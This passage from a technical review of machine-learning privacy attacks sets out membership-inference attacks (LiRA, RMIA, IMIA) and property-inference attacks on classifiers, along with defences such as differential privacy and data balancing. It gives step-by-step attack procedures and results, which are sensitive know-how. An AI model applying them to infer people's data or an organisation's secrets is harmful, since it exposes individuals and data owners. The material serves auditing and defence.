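Four years earlier, Suri and Evans had described a different harm, in which the victim is the organisation that owns the data. One of their examples is the spam filter that might reveal a company's poor quarter. In another, an organisation publishes a model trained on a graph of its own servers, and an attacker infers the graph's *effective diameter*, the number of steps within which 90% of pairs of nodes can reach each other. This number has little value in itself, but many botnet detectors use it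 as a warning sign. An attacker who knows it can build a botnet that matches the network's normal shape and is harder to notice. Earlier work on privacy definitions also treated some aggregates as secrets, such as the distribution of a shipping company's vehicle routes.

These examples show that a low risk to individuals is not a reason for developers to ignore the attack. They do not refute the 2025 argument, which concerns only personal privacy.

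The claim about individuals also has a gap. Learning that someone is in a dataset can reveal a disease that everyone in it shares, and a similar inference works when membership is known first. If a neighbour already knows that a man's record was used to train a clinic's model, and then infers that nearly all the records came from patients with a certain disease, the neighbour learns that he probably has the disease. The inference is strong only when the proportion of patients with the disease is close to 0% or 100%. On the census models, the attacks were also best at telling whether a group was entirely absent.

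A statistic can harm a group even when it reveals little about each member. If an insurer could infer from a company's model that an unusually large share of its staff had a costly illness, it might charge all of them more for cover. The insurer would need a fairly precise estimate. The X-ray attack was precise enough, but the attacks on the census data, with typical errors of 23 points or more, were not.

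## From one meta-classifier to a separate test for each record, 2021 to 2026

Research on membership inference moved away from the shared meta-classifier. Shokri and colleagues had trained one attack classifier per class, and each made the same prediction for any two records on which the victim model returned the same confidences. The strongest attacks since 2021 instead compare the victim's output on a record with shadow models' outputs on that same record.

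### Why one rule for all records fails

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to see how much records differ. For individual images, they compared the errors of models trained on the image with those of models not trained on it. Some images had a small error either way. Others had a large error unless the model had trained on them, and a few were hard to fit even then.

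High confidence can therefore mean that a record was in the training data or that it is easy. An attacker who wants few false positives needs a strict threshold, but many easy records outside the training data will still pass it. This is why the simple error threshold found no members at a low false-positive rate.

Carlini and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each class raised the AUC by about two points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but improved neither accuracy nor the share of members identified at low false-positive rates. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that using a separate threshold for each record helps much more.

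### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, tests each record x, with correct class y, as follows:

1. Train shadow models on random halves of a dataset that contains x, so that about half of them learn from x.
2. Take each shadow model's confidence p in class y and convert it to a score, φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores of the models trained on x, with mean μ_in and variance σ_in². Fit another to the scores of the remaining models, with mean μ_out and variance σ_out².
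4. Compute the victim's score, φ_obs, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second:

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ_out²)

5. Call x a member if this *likelihood ratio*, Λ, is above a chosen threshold.

The conversion in step 2 is needed because confidences bunch near 0 and 1 and do not follow a bell curve. It spreads them out, so confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 become scores of 4.6 and 6.9.

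The ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. If both distributions are known exactly, no other test finds more members at the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal, because it uses a single number from the victim model and estimates the distributions from a limited set of shadow models.

As an invented example, suppose that both curves have a variance of 1 and that the victim scores 3 on each of two records, a confidence of about 95%. For record A, shadow models average 3 if they trained on it and 1 if they did not. The ratio is

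Λ = e^(−(3 − 3)²/2) / e^(−(3 − 1)²/2) = e² ≈ 7.4

For record B, the averages are 3 and 2.8, and the ratio is e^0.02, or about 1.02, so the victim's output on B is almost no evidence of membership. Its output on A is 7.4 times as likely if A was a member as if it was not. An attack classifier given only the 95% confidence could not distinguish the two records. Even for A, the evidence is moderate, because if only one candidate in a hundred is a member, a ratio of 7.4 raises the probability of membership from 1% to about 7%.

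The same shadow models can test every record in the dataset, because each record is in about half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most experiments and 64 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

### Comparison with the original attack

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA and earlier attacks against the same victim models. The earlier attacks included one by Shokri and colleagues and a 2019 attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues, which sets each record's threshold midway between the two shadow-model averages. The table gives the share of members each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

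| Attack | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

LiRA found 28 times as many members as the original attack on CIFAR-10 and 17 times as many on CIFAR-100, although its accuracy was only four to eight percentage points higher. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it still found 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100, while the original attack found essentially none. The comparison did not disadvantage the original attack, because its shadow models could share training records with the victim model, which Shokri and colleagues had not allowed.

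The team also added LiRA's components one at a time on CIFAR-10. An attack that converted the confidences and queried altered copies of each image, but didn't use per-record thresholds, found 0.1% of members. Per-record thresholds alone found 1.7%. Adding the conversion raised this to 1.9%, then fitting the bell curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies raised it to 8.4%.

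Bell curves let the attacker estimate how rare an extreme score is. An attacker who only counts how many of 256 shadow models score higher than the victim cannot aim for a false-positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Gains from extra shadow models tapered off after about 64. With fewer, the attack worked better with one variance for all records, because each record had too few scores to estimate its own.

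Unusual records are the most exposed to the attack. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images from other sources to the CIFAR-10 training data and measured the distance between each image's two curves, |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out). In the invented example, this is 1 for record A and 0.1 for record B. The distance was close to zero for most ordinary CIFAR-10 images, somewhat larger for similar photographs from ImageNet, and largest for images with deliberately wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising the individual images.

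### Testing a record without training on it

Half of LiRA's shadow models must train on the record, so the attacker has to train new ones whenever a new record comes up. A cheaper *offline* form uses only models trained in advance without the record. It keeps μ_out and σ_out and computes how unusual the victim's score would be for a non-member:

Λ = 1 − Pr(Z > φ_obs), where Z follows N(μ_out, σ_out²)

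In the example, a score of 3 is at the 98th percentile for record A and the 58th for record B.

Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline form found at most 20% fewer members than the full, *online* attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but others found a much larger gap. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the original code on CIFAR-10 and got an AUC of 0.55 offline and 0.72 online. Jebreel and Sánchez found 3.3% of members offline and 10.3% online at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

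### Comparing a record with other records

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed RMIA, the robust membership inference attack, to need fewer shadow models. It starts from the ratio

r(x) = (victim's confidence in x's correct class) / (average confidence of the shadow models)

To judge whether r(x) is large, the attacker computes the same ratio for many records z from the general population, which are unlikely to be in the training data. The score is the share of these records for which r(x)/r(z) is at least γ, a threshold the attacker chooses, usually 1 or slightly more.

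Suppose the victim's confidence is 0.9 and the shadow models average 0.6, so r(x) = 1.5. If 970 of 1,000 population records have a ratio of 1.5 or less, the score with γ = 1 is 0.97. About 3% of non-members would score that high, so the attacker can choose a false-positive rate directly.

RMIA needs fewer shadow models than LiRA because it estimates only an average for each record, while LiRA also estimates the spread. The population records require extra queries but no extra training. In the offline form, the attacker scales up the average from models trained without x to approximate the average over models trained with and without x.

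The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Shadow models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53; 0.5% | – | 0.69; 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.54; 0.7% | 0.64; 0.8% | 0.70; 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.55; 1.0% | 0.67; 1.4% | 0.71; 2.9% |
| 127 (254 for online LiRA) | 0.55; 1.4% | 0.72; 3.4% | 0.72; 4.2% |

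RMIA's AUC was close to its maximum with just one shadow model. But RMIA found more than three times as many members with 127 shadow models as with one, so an attacker who needs confident answers still benefits from training more of them. On ImageNet, where the victim models had 20 times as much training data, RMIA with four shadow models found only 0.45% of members at the same false-positive rate.

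Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute much of RMIA's strength to the comparison with population records. But in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) prove that when γ = 1, online RMIA ranks records in the same order as their attack, BASE, which uses the logarithm of r(x) and no population records. Comparing every record with the same population turns r(x) into a percentile, which does not change the order. In that case, the population helps the attacker choose a threshold but does not help separate members from non-members.

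### Making shadow models imitate the victim

Ordinary shadow models don't learn from the victim's outputs, although the attacker can query it. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) queried the victim to train a copy that reproduces its outputs, and saved the copy after every pass over the data. They copied one shadow model in the same way. They then fed the errors of the successive saved copies on a record to an ordinary attack classifier.

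This helps distinguish easy non-members from members with an equally small final error, because the copies reach that error early on the non-members and tend to reach it more gradually on the members. On CINIC-10, a larger collection that combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs, the attack found 5.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at least six times as many as any other attack tested. A shared classifier can therefore work at low false-positive rates if its inputs capture how difficult each record is. However, the victim models were heavily overfitted, with training accuracies above 90% on CINIC-10 and test accuracies between 52% and 66%.

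Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, combined imitation with a separate test for each record. In the offline form, their attack, IMIA, works as follows:

1. Train a new network to reproduce the victim's confidences on the attacker's own records, which the victim probably never saw. This network shows how the victim treats non-members.
2. Save it, then continue training it on selected "pivot" records with their correct labels. The result shows how the victim would treat those records if they were members.
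3. Repeat to obtain a small set of both kinds of model.
4. For a record x, take the non-member scores from the step 1 models. Take the member scores from the step 2 models' outputs on pivot records that resemble x.
5. Compare the victim's score on x with the averages of the two groups.

In step 1, the training penalty gives extra weight to the correct class and to the wrong class to which the victim model assigns the highest probability. With ten classes, each of these two counts about four times as much as any other class.

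Imitation reduces the random variation between shadow models, which makes the two groups of scores easier to separate. If the standard deviation for record A in the earlier example fell from 1 to 0.5, LiRA's ratio would rise from 7.4 to about 3,000.

Du and colleagues report that IMIA needs less than 5% of the computation of the leading attacks. They say a full LiRA run on CIFAR-10 takes about six days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing, IMIA found over nine times as many members as the best earlier offline attack at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. With so few images, that rate allows no false positives, so one unusual non-member can change the result considerably.

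### Sharing parts between shadow models

Bai and colleagues reduced the training time by building many shadow models from shared parts. Their method, SHAPOOL, uses a *mixture of experts*, a network in which each layer has several interchangeable blocks, called experts. Each pathway through the network uses one expert per layer and serves as a shadow model. With three experts in each of four layers, 12 experts form 3⁴ = 81 pathways.

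Pathways that share experts behave alike, so they add little information. The same was true of the copies that Bai and colleagues made by deleting weights from existing shadow models. Bai and colleagues also found that attacks work best when every shadow model has its own training subset. SHAPOOL therefore assigns each training record to fixed, randomly chosen pathways and penalises pairs of pathways that give similar outputs. It also adjusts undertrained pathways to behave more like independently trained models.

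Bai and colleagues report that the shared models improve existing attacks when the attacker can train only a few shadow models, and that they match a large set of independent models with much less computation.

### Victims adapted from pretrained networks

Many developers now use *transfer learning*, in which they adapt a network pretrained on a large public collection to a small dataset of their own. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, a different team from SHAPOOL's developers, compared eight attacks on models trained this way. They adapted two pretrained image networks to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PatchCamelyon, a two-class collection of tissue images, and repeated most tests ten times.

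LiRA did best in most settings. RMIA's results depended on γ, which an attacker has to choose without knowing which records the victim model was trained on. For most attacks, success fell as a power law in the number of training examples per class, so each doubling of the examples cut success by roughly the same factor.

The exception was a white-box attack on PatchCamelyon with many examples per class, which did considerably better than the black-box attacks. But it needs the victim model's parameters and every training record except the one being tested. A developer auditing their own model would probably have both, but an outsider seldom would. The shadow models also used the victim's exact training settings, so these results apply to a well-informed attacker.

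### When the shadow models differ from the victim

Carlini and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch between the shadow models and the victim. In the first test, on CINIC-10, the offline attack's shadow models shared no training records with the victim. The attack did equally well, whereas separating the data had ruined several property inference results. A membership attacker already has the record being tested and needs other training data only to produce models that behave like the victim.

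When the victim was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on data from a different source, the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, the attack found fewer members at low false-positive rates. But its AUC was much higher, so by that measure alone the mismatch would have appeared to help the attacker. The team could not explain the higher AUC.

The team then varied the training procedure. Using a similar architecture instead of the victim's, or a different optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters), had little effect. The attack weakened most when the attacker guessed wrongly how the owner had cropped, mirrored or otherwise altered the training images.

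Carlini and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 models that another researcher had trained and published. Against one of these, a 34-layer network, LiRA found about 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the shadow models had the same architecture, and about 4% when they were 18-layer or 50-layer versions. This is good evidence that the attack works on a model the attacker did not train, though the shadow models were trained with the publisher's code on images from the same collection.

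Membership inference is also harder when non-members come from a different source than the training data. Zarifzadeh and colleagues trained victim models on CIFAR-10 and drew the non-members from CINIC-10. Offline LiRA did little better than guessing, even with 127 shadow models, and RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than that of the other offline shadow-model attack they tested. This matters to an attacker who uses membership inference to check candidate training records, because most of the candidates may look nothing like the real data.

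### Classes the shadow models never saw

The mismatch is most severe when the attacker has no examples of the record's class. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an auditor checking whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse images. The law restricts access to these images so tightly that the auditor cannot train shadow models on them.

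They simulated the problem with harmless images by removing one class at a time from the attacker's data, then tested offline LiRA with 16 shadow models on the missing class. Averaged over 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, the attack found 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1%. It often did worse than applying a single error threshold to all records.

A shadow model trained without any examples of a class gives that class almost no probability, so ordinary confidence from the victim looks like evidence of membership. Suppose a non-member scores 1 on the victim. If shadow models trained with the class also average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, the offline test puts the record at the 50th percentile. If shadow models trained without the class average −1, with the same standard deviation, the record is at the 98th percentile, and an attacker with a threshold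 at the 95th would wrongly call it a member.

Shifting every record by exactly two points would cause many false positives but keep the records in the same order. Thaker and colleagues measured false positives on the missing class itself, so such a shift alone would not have lowered their result. The shadow models must also have lost information about which records in the class are easy or hard.

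RMIA often did even worse, because it divides the victim's confidence by the shadow models' average confidence. If the victim's confidence is 0.6, the ratio is 1 when the average is 0.6, but 60 when the average is 0.01.

*Quantile regression* worked better. It trains a single model to predict, from a record's features, the score that only a small share of similar non-members would exceed. This model learns from the victim model's scores on known non-members, so the attack doesn't need a model that can recognise the missing class. It found 3.8% of members on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 1%. On individual classes, it found up to 11 times as many members as the shadow-model attacks, but its advantage was small on CINIC-10.

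Even the better attack would be of limited use to the auditor. If 1% of the candidate records were members, fewer than 4% of the records the attack flagged would be members.

### Mismatch on graph networks

Lassila and colleagues studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Each prediction also depends on neighbouring nodes, so adding a node to the training data changes both its own output and its neighbours' outputs. G-BASE, their version of BASE for graphs, measures both changes.

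On the larger graphs, attacks with a trained classifier did no better than guessing. With eight shadow models that matched the victim model, G-BASE found about 3% to 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% on three of these graphs.

The team also designed a harder test in which the victim's architecture, optimiser and training-set size differ from the attacker's. An outsider is likely to get several such details wrong at once, but Carlini and colleagues varied only one at a time in their tests. The signal is weak even with matched models, which leaves little margin for such errors.

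### A re-evaluation under realistic conditions

In 2026, Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on victims trained more carefully to avoid overfitting. They used 256 shadow models and treated each in turn as the victim, so shadow models and victims always had the same design. The table gives their results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10. To measure the share of members found, they set the threshold using the victim's own records, as most earlier studies had done. To measure precision, they set it using the other shadow models, as a real attacker would have to, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

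| Victim's training | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Precision, 1 in 10 are members | Precision, 1 in 100 are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99% | 95% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 91% | 67% |
| The same, from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.5% | 71% | 49% |

The better-trained victims were more accurate and harder to attack. The gap between training and test accuracy, which is the usual indicator, would have predicted this poorly. In the first row, the gap was only six points, but the average error was 71 times as large on test images as on training images. The stronger measures reduced that ratio to 1.9. Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that developers monitor the ratio as a simple warning sign, since they can compute it without running an attack.

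Some victims had much lower precision than the averages suggest. For the victims in the second row, the false-positive rate averaged 0.033% instead of the intended 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%, so the threshold must have failed badly for a few of them. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, the flagged records pooled from all victims would have a precision of only about 6%. An attacker with a single victim could not tell whether the threshold had failed for it. Using one variance for all records largely prevented such failures and raised the average precision from 67% to 80%.

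This problem arose even though the shadow models and victims had the same architecture, training procedure and data source. Any mismatch would probably make the threshold even less reliable.

Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds. On average, about half of the records flagged by either of two runs were flagged by both. Of the 4,833 records flagged in at least one run, only 367 were flagged in all 12. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable. Two runs shared an average of 330 of their 500 most exposed records, but only 134 records were in the top 500 in all 12 runs. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed records therefore needs to combine several runs or protect a longer list.

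## Mismatch, limited outputs and defences in property inference, 2022 onward

Property inference can also work without a meta-classifier. In tests by Suri and Evans, an attack that used only a model's accuracy sometimes matched a white-box meta-classifier. In 2022, Suri and colleagues introduced a stronger attack that needs only the victim model's outputs and requires no meta-classifier. They used it to measure how much weaker the attack becomes when the attacker does not know how the owner built the model, and then to test defences.

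### The KL divergence attack

The attacker trains shadow models on two candidate distributions, such as 50% and 20% women, and collects a query set X with equal numbers of records from each. The victim M and every shadow model N return a probability for each class c. The attacker compares two models by the KL divergence between their probabilities, averaged over the query set:

D(N‖M) = average over x in X of Σ_c N(x)_c log(N(x)_c / M(x)_c)

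The attacker then pairs a shadow model N from the first distribution with a shadow model P from the second, and computes the pair's vote:

λ = D(N‖M) − D(P‖M)

A positive vote means the victim's predictions are closer to P's. The attacker adds up the votes of all pairs and chooses the second distribution if the total is positive.

Suppose that, on a single query, the victim M gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while N gives 0.5 and 0.5 and P gives 0.8 and 0.2. Then D(N‖M) is about 0.087 and D(P‖M) is about 0.026, so λ is 0.061 and the pair votes for the second distribution.

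Suri and colleagues trained 50 shadow models per distribution, which makes 2,500 pairs. To save time, they used a random 80% of the pairs, and they rescaled the differences before the vote.

They attribute the attack's advantage over earlier black-box attacks to these pairs, whose number grows much faster than the number of models. This explanation is doubtful, because all 2,500 votes come from only 100 divergences, one per shadow model, and adding up the votes as in the formula amounts to comparing the two groups' average divergences. The advantage more likely comes from using the full probabilities on every query and having no parameters to fit. An output-based meta-classifier receives the same kind of probabilities but has to learn from 100 examples which of them matter.

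### Comparison with earlier attacks

The team tested 12 combinations of task and property, keeping the attacker's and victim's data separate. In most of them, the attack had to distinguish a share of 50% from every other share between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The table shows average distinguishing accuracy for six of the combinations.

| Victim's task | Property | Threshold Test | Output-based meta-classifier | White-box meta-classifier | KL attack |
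|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, census | Women | 61.3% | 54.4% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| Hospital procedure, Texas | Women | 51.2% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 82.5% |
| Smiling, photographs | Women | 55.4% | 60.9% | 68.4% | 85.3% |
| Open mouth, photographs | Wavy hair | 50.6% | 52.3% | 86.1% | 62.1% |
| Age, X-rays | Girls | 64.0% | 77.9% | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| Subject area, citation graph | Average links | 50.1% | 55.4% | 71.9% | 92.6% |

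The KL attack beat both black-box attacks in all 12 combinations. It beat the white-box meta-classifier in nine, although the meta-classifier had 16 times as many shadow models. The averages include easy comparisons, such as training data with 50% women against data with none, so accuracy on similar proportions was below average.

Suri and colleagues give two reasons why the white-box attack performed poorly. It uses raw parameters as features instead of comparing the models' predictions, and it must learn to find relevant patterns among a very large number of parameters. The results on photographs show that parameters can still hold information that the outputs barely reveal. The white-box attack was far ahead in the case of wavy hair, which is almost uncorrelated with an open mouth.

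A stronger correlation between task and property did not reliably make the KL attack more accurate. On four combinations of photograph tasks and properties, its accuracy was 62.1% at a correlation of about 0, 85.3% at about 0.14, 86.3% at about 0.28 and 76.7% at about 0.42.

The Texas result conflicts with the paper's text, in which Suri and colleagues describe leakage from the hospital data as very low, which they find surprising. In their results table, the KL attack scores 82.5% for sex, 81.6% for race and 82.4% for ethnicity, about as high as on the census data. The description does fit the three older attacks, which scored between 50.0% and 52.4%, so the team may have written it before running the KL attack. If the table is right, the hospital models were as exposed as the census models, and the older attacks did not detect the leakage.

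### What an attacker loses by knowing less

The attack was less accurate but still usable with fewer shadow models. When inferring the share of women in the census data, its accuracy was 73.0% with five shadow models per distribution, 82.5% with 50 and 89.7% with 400.

Architecture mattered more. The next table gives the attack's accuracy on the same census task for each pair of victim and shadow models.

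| Victim | Random forest shadow models | Linear shadow models | Two-layer network shadow models | Three-layer network shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Linear model | 93.2% | 100.0% | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Two-layer network | 69.7% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Three-layer network | 69.3% | 56.3% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

The averages of 86.9% for similar learning capacity and 72.7% for different capacity come from this table, with the two networks counted as one group and the random forest and linear model as the other. The averages don't show that linear shadow models were nearly useless against a network, while network shadow models worked fairly well against a linear victim. Three-layer shadow models never scored below 80.8%, so an attacker who had to guess the architecture would have done best with the most flexible one, at least on this dataset.

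Many image classifiers start with a *feature extractor*, a ready-made network that turns each picture into a list of numbers for a smaller network to classify. Earlier tests often let the attacker use the same extractor as the victim. On the X-rays, the attack's average accuracy fell from 96.7% to 91.2% when the victim was a large network trained from scratch. On the photographs, it fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the attacker used an extractor and the victim did not. The extractor also lowered the shadow models' accuracy at classifying photographs from about 92% to 82%.

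When a service returns only labels, an attacker has no probabilities to compare. Suri and colleagues replaced each label with a probability of 0.99 for the predicted class and 0.01 for the alternative. Attack accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.8% for women in the photographs, from 82.5% to 77.3% for women in the census data, and from 99.8% to 96.3% for age in the X-rays. Querying ten slightly altered copies of each record and averaging the labels recovered one to three percentage points.

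These tests mostly relaxed one assumption at a time. The attacker always knew both candidate distributions and had data from the same source as the victim's, which the team acknowledges is often unrealistic.

### Why a model reveals its training distribution

Hartmann and colleagues identified three causes of this leakage so that a defence could address them. They demonstrated each with linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data.

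The first is a real difference in how the features relate to the label. In their example, a shop's model of who buys surfboards learns that sales rise in June if customers live in the northern hemisphere, and the opposite if they live in the southern. Anyone who can query the model can tell which hemisphere the customers live in. A perfect model would reveal the most, so reducing this leakage conflicts with making the model accurate.

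The second is a model of the wrong form. Suppose the true rule is y = x + 1 in both candidate datasets, but the owner fits a line through the origin, y = bx. The best slope is b = Σxy / Σx². With invented inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the slope is 20/14, or 1.43, and with inputs of 2, 4 and 6, it is 68/56, or 1.21. The slope reveals which inputs the owner used, although the rule is the same for both. Collecting more data would not remove this leak, because the slopes would settle at different values.

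The third source of leakage is a limited amount of data. Even when the model has the right form, the fitted slope varies from sample to sample, with a variance of roughly σ²/(n·s²), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, n is the number of records and s² is the variance of the inputs. Doubling every input divides the variance of the slope by four, so a slope far from the true value is evidence that the model was trained on the narrower dataset. This leakage shrinks as n grows.

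Hartmann and colleagues then trained small neural networks on synthetic data designed to isolate each cause of leakage, and attacked them with a white-box and a black-box meta-classifier. When the relationship between inputs and labels differed across the distributions, networks that fitted the data better leaked more. When the relationship was the same and the attacker had to estimate a continuous property, networks stopped early in training generally leaked more than well-fitted ones. Larger training sets gave some protection, but the white-box attack was perfect at every size when it only had to choose between two distributions.

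A developer therefore cannot tell in advance whether improving a model will increase or reduce leakage. Suri and colleagues found that their photograph classifiers leaked a lot after a single pass over the data and more as they improved, then less once they began to overfit. Overfitting makes membership inference easier, so a developer who overfitted a model to hide a proportion would expose individual records.

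To address the first cause, Hartmann and colleagues suggest *causal learning*, which is meant to predict the label only from features that influence it, not from those merely correlated with it. They tested one such method, invariant risk minimisation, on data from four simulated contributors. One feature caused the label, and the other was an effect of the label that predicted it more reliably for some contributors than for others. The attacker had to infer whether the fourth contributor had taken part.

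The method protected against the white-box attack almost as well as using a model that saw only the causal feature. It helped less against the black-box attack, but was still clearly better than ordinary training. It also made predictions somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. Even the model that saw only the causal feature leaked some information, partly because leaving out the fourth contributor made the training set smaller.

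### Why differential privacy protects records but not proportions

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. If two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any outcome under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a very small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Developers usually apply it to networks with DP-SGD, a training method that caps each record's influence on every update and adds random noise.

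The guarantee directly limits membership inference. If the outcome is that an attack calls a record a member, then

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can find more than about 2.7% of members. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024) derives limits specific to DP-SGD, for membership inference and for guessing a missing field in a record, by bounding how different the noisy updates could look for two versions of the record.

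A proportion depends on many records. Changing a dataset of 10,000 people from 38% to 65% women means replacing 2,700 records. Differential privacy's factor of e^ε applies once for each replacement, so at ε = 1 the limit becomes e^2700, which is too large to rule anything out. Differential privacy also allows an owner to publish the share of women almost exactly. At ε = 1, adding noise of about one person to the count is enough, and this changes the share by about 0.01 percentage points. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) make the same point about noise in general in *QuanText*, noting that it largely cancels out in a total because it averages zero.

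Ateniese and colleagues argued in 2013 that differential privacy does not address their attack. They cited a clustering model that still revealed Google traffic when trained with privacy noise, but they judged this from plots and did not measure an attack's accuracy. Suri and colleagues add that the attacker's data overlapped with the victim's, which may have hidden some of the noise's protection.

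### Defences against an attacker who copies them

Suri and colleagues repeated the test with the KL attack and separate census data. They also tried randomly flipping some training labels, which Ganju and colleagues had proposed, and balancing the data before training. The table gives the victim model's accuracy at its own task and the attack's accuracy at inferring the share of women. The last column shows the results when the attacker applied the same defence to the shadow models. A dash marks a test the team did not report.

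| Defence | Victim's accuracy | Attack, ordinary shadow models | Attack, shadow models with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% | – |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |
| Flipping 20% of labels | 77.3% | 78.9% | – |
| Flipping 40% of labels | 74.9% | 70.0% | – |
| Removing records to balance the data | 77.5% | 56.7% | 80.4% |
| Duplicating records to balance the data | 77.3% | 51.9% | – |

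The drop to 69.3% under DP-SGD came from a mismatch between the shadow and victim models, not from any loss of information about the proportion. When the attacker also trained the shadow models with DP-SGD, the attack did better than against an undefended model, a result Suri and colleagues do not explain. An attacker could realistically copy the defence, because organisations that release differentially private models often publish the value of ε.

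Label flipping has not been tested in the same way here, and how much it reduces accuracy depends on the task. Flipping 40% of the labels made the photograph classifier barely more accurate than guessing.

*Adversarial training*, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it, raised attack accuracy on the photographs from 85.3% to 88.3% at a moderate strength. Attack accuracy fell to 58.9% only at the highest strength, where the classifier's own accuracy had also dropped from 92% to 76%.

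### Changing the proportion before training

Balancing the data is the most direct defence. An owner with 700 records about women and 300 about men can delete 400 of the women's records, or duplicate men's records until the numbers are equal. The model then trains on data in which half the records are about women, whatever the original share was.

Deleting records lowered the attack's average accuracy to 53.7% on the photographs and 59.1% on the X-rays, where the property was age. Duplicating records gave similar results, at 53.8% and 60.2%. The victim models lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy. With altered copies of photographs instead of exact duplicates, the attack was still 61.0% accurate.

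An attacker who also balanced their shadow data by deleting records regained most of the lost accuracy on the census data, as the table shows. This attacker reached 64.7% on the photographs and only 50.0% on the X-rays. The remaining clue to a dataset's original proportions is probably its size after balancing. A dataset with 20% women keeps only 40% of its records, while one that was already balanced keeps them all. An owner could remove this clue by cutting every dataset to the same size, though the team did not test this.

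Suri and colleagues also considered an attacker who holds some of the original records. The attacker can estimate which group lost records by testing which of the known records are still in the training data. This reached 65.9% on the X-rays but no more than 57.1% on the other two datasets. The X-ray set was small, so the known records could make up a large part of it.

The defence can also change the model's errors unequally. On the X-rays, precision rose for some groups and fell for others, by up to 20%. The owner must also know which property to hide, because balancing a dataset by sex does not hide its distribution of age or income, and balancing it by many properties at once would leave few records.

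### Removing a property after training

Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, tried to remove the property from a trained model. In their method, *property unlearning*, the owner trains a white-box meta-classifier against their own model. The owner then adjusts the model's parameters in small gradient steps, as in ordinary training, until the meta-classifier gives both candidate properties a probability of 0.5.

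Before unlearning, the meta-classifiers that guided it were at least 99% accurate on models trained on handwritten digits, census records and photographs of faces. Afterwards, they could not infer the property in any test, and the models had lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average. Suri and colleagues say the method causes large drops in accuracy, which does not match these figures.

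A second meta-classifier could still infer the property for most of the models, so Stock and colleagues unlearned each of 200 digit models against 15 meta-classifiers in turn, then tested it on five others. The average output settled near 0.5, as it would if the property were hidden, but some individual meta-classifiers still gave the right answer with high confidence for nearly every model, while others now gave the wrong answer with high confidence. Consistently wrong answers also leak the property, because an attacker who trained on unlearned shadow models would learn to reverse them.

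To find out why, the team used LIME, a tool that estimates which inputs most affect a classifier's decision. They applied it to two meta-classifiers trained on the same shadow models. The two relied on clearly different weights of the same digit network, which has 101,770 parameters. Changing the weights that one meta-classifier relies on therefore leaves many weights that another can use.

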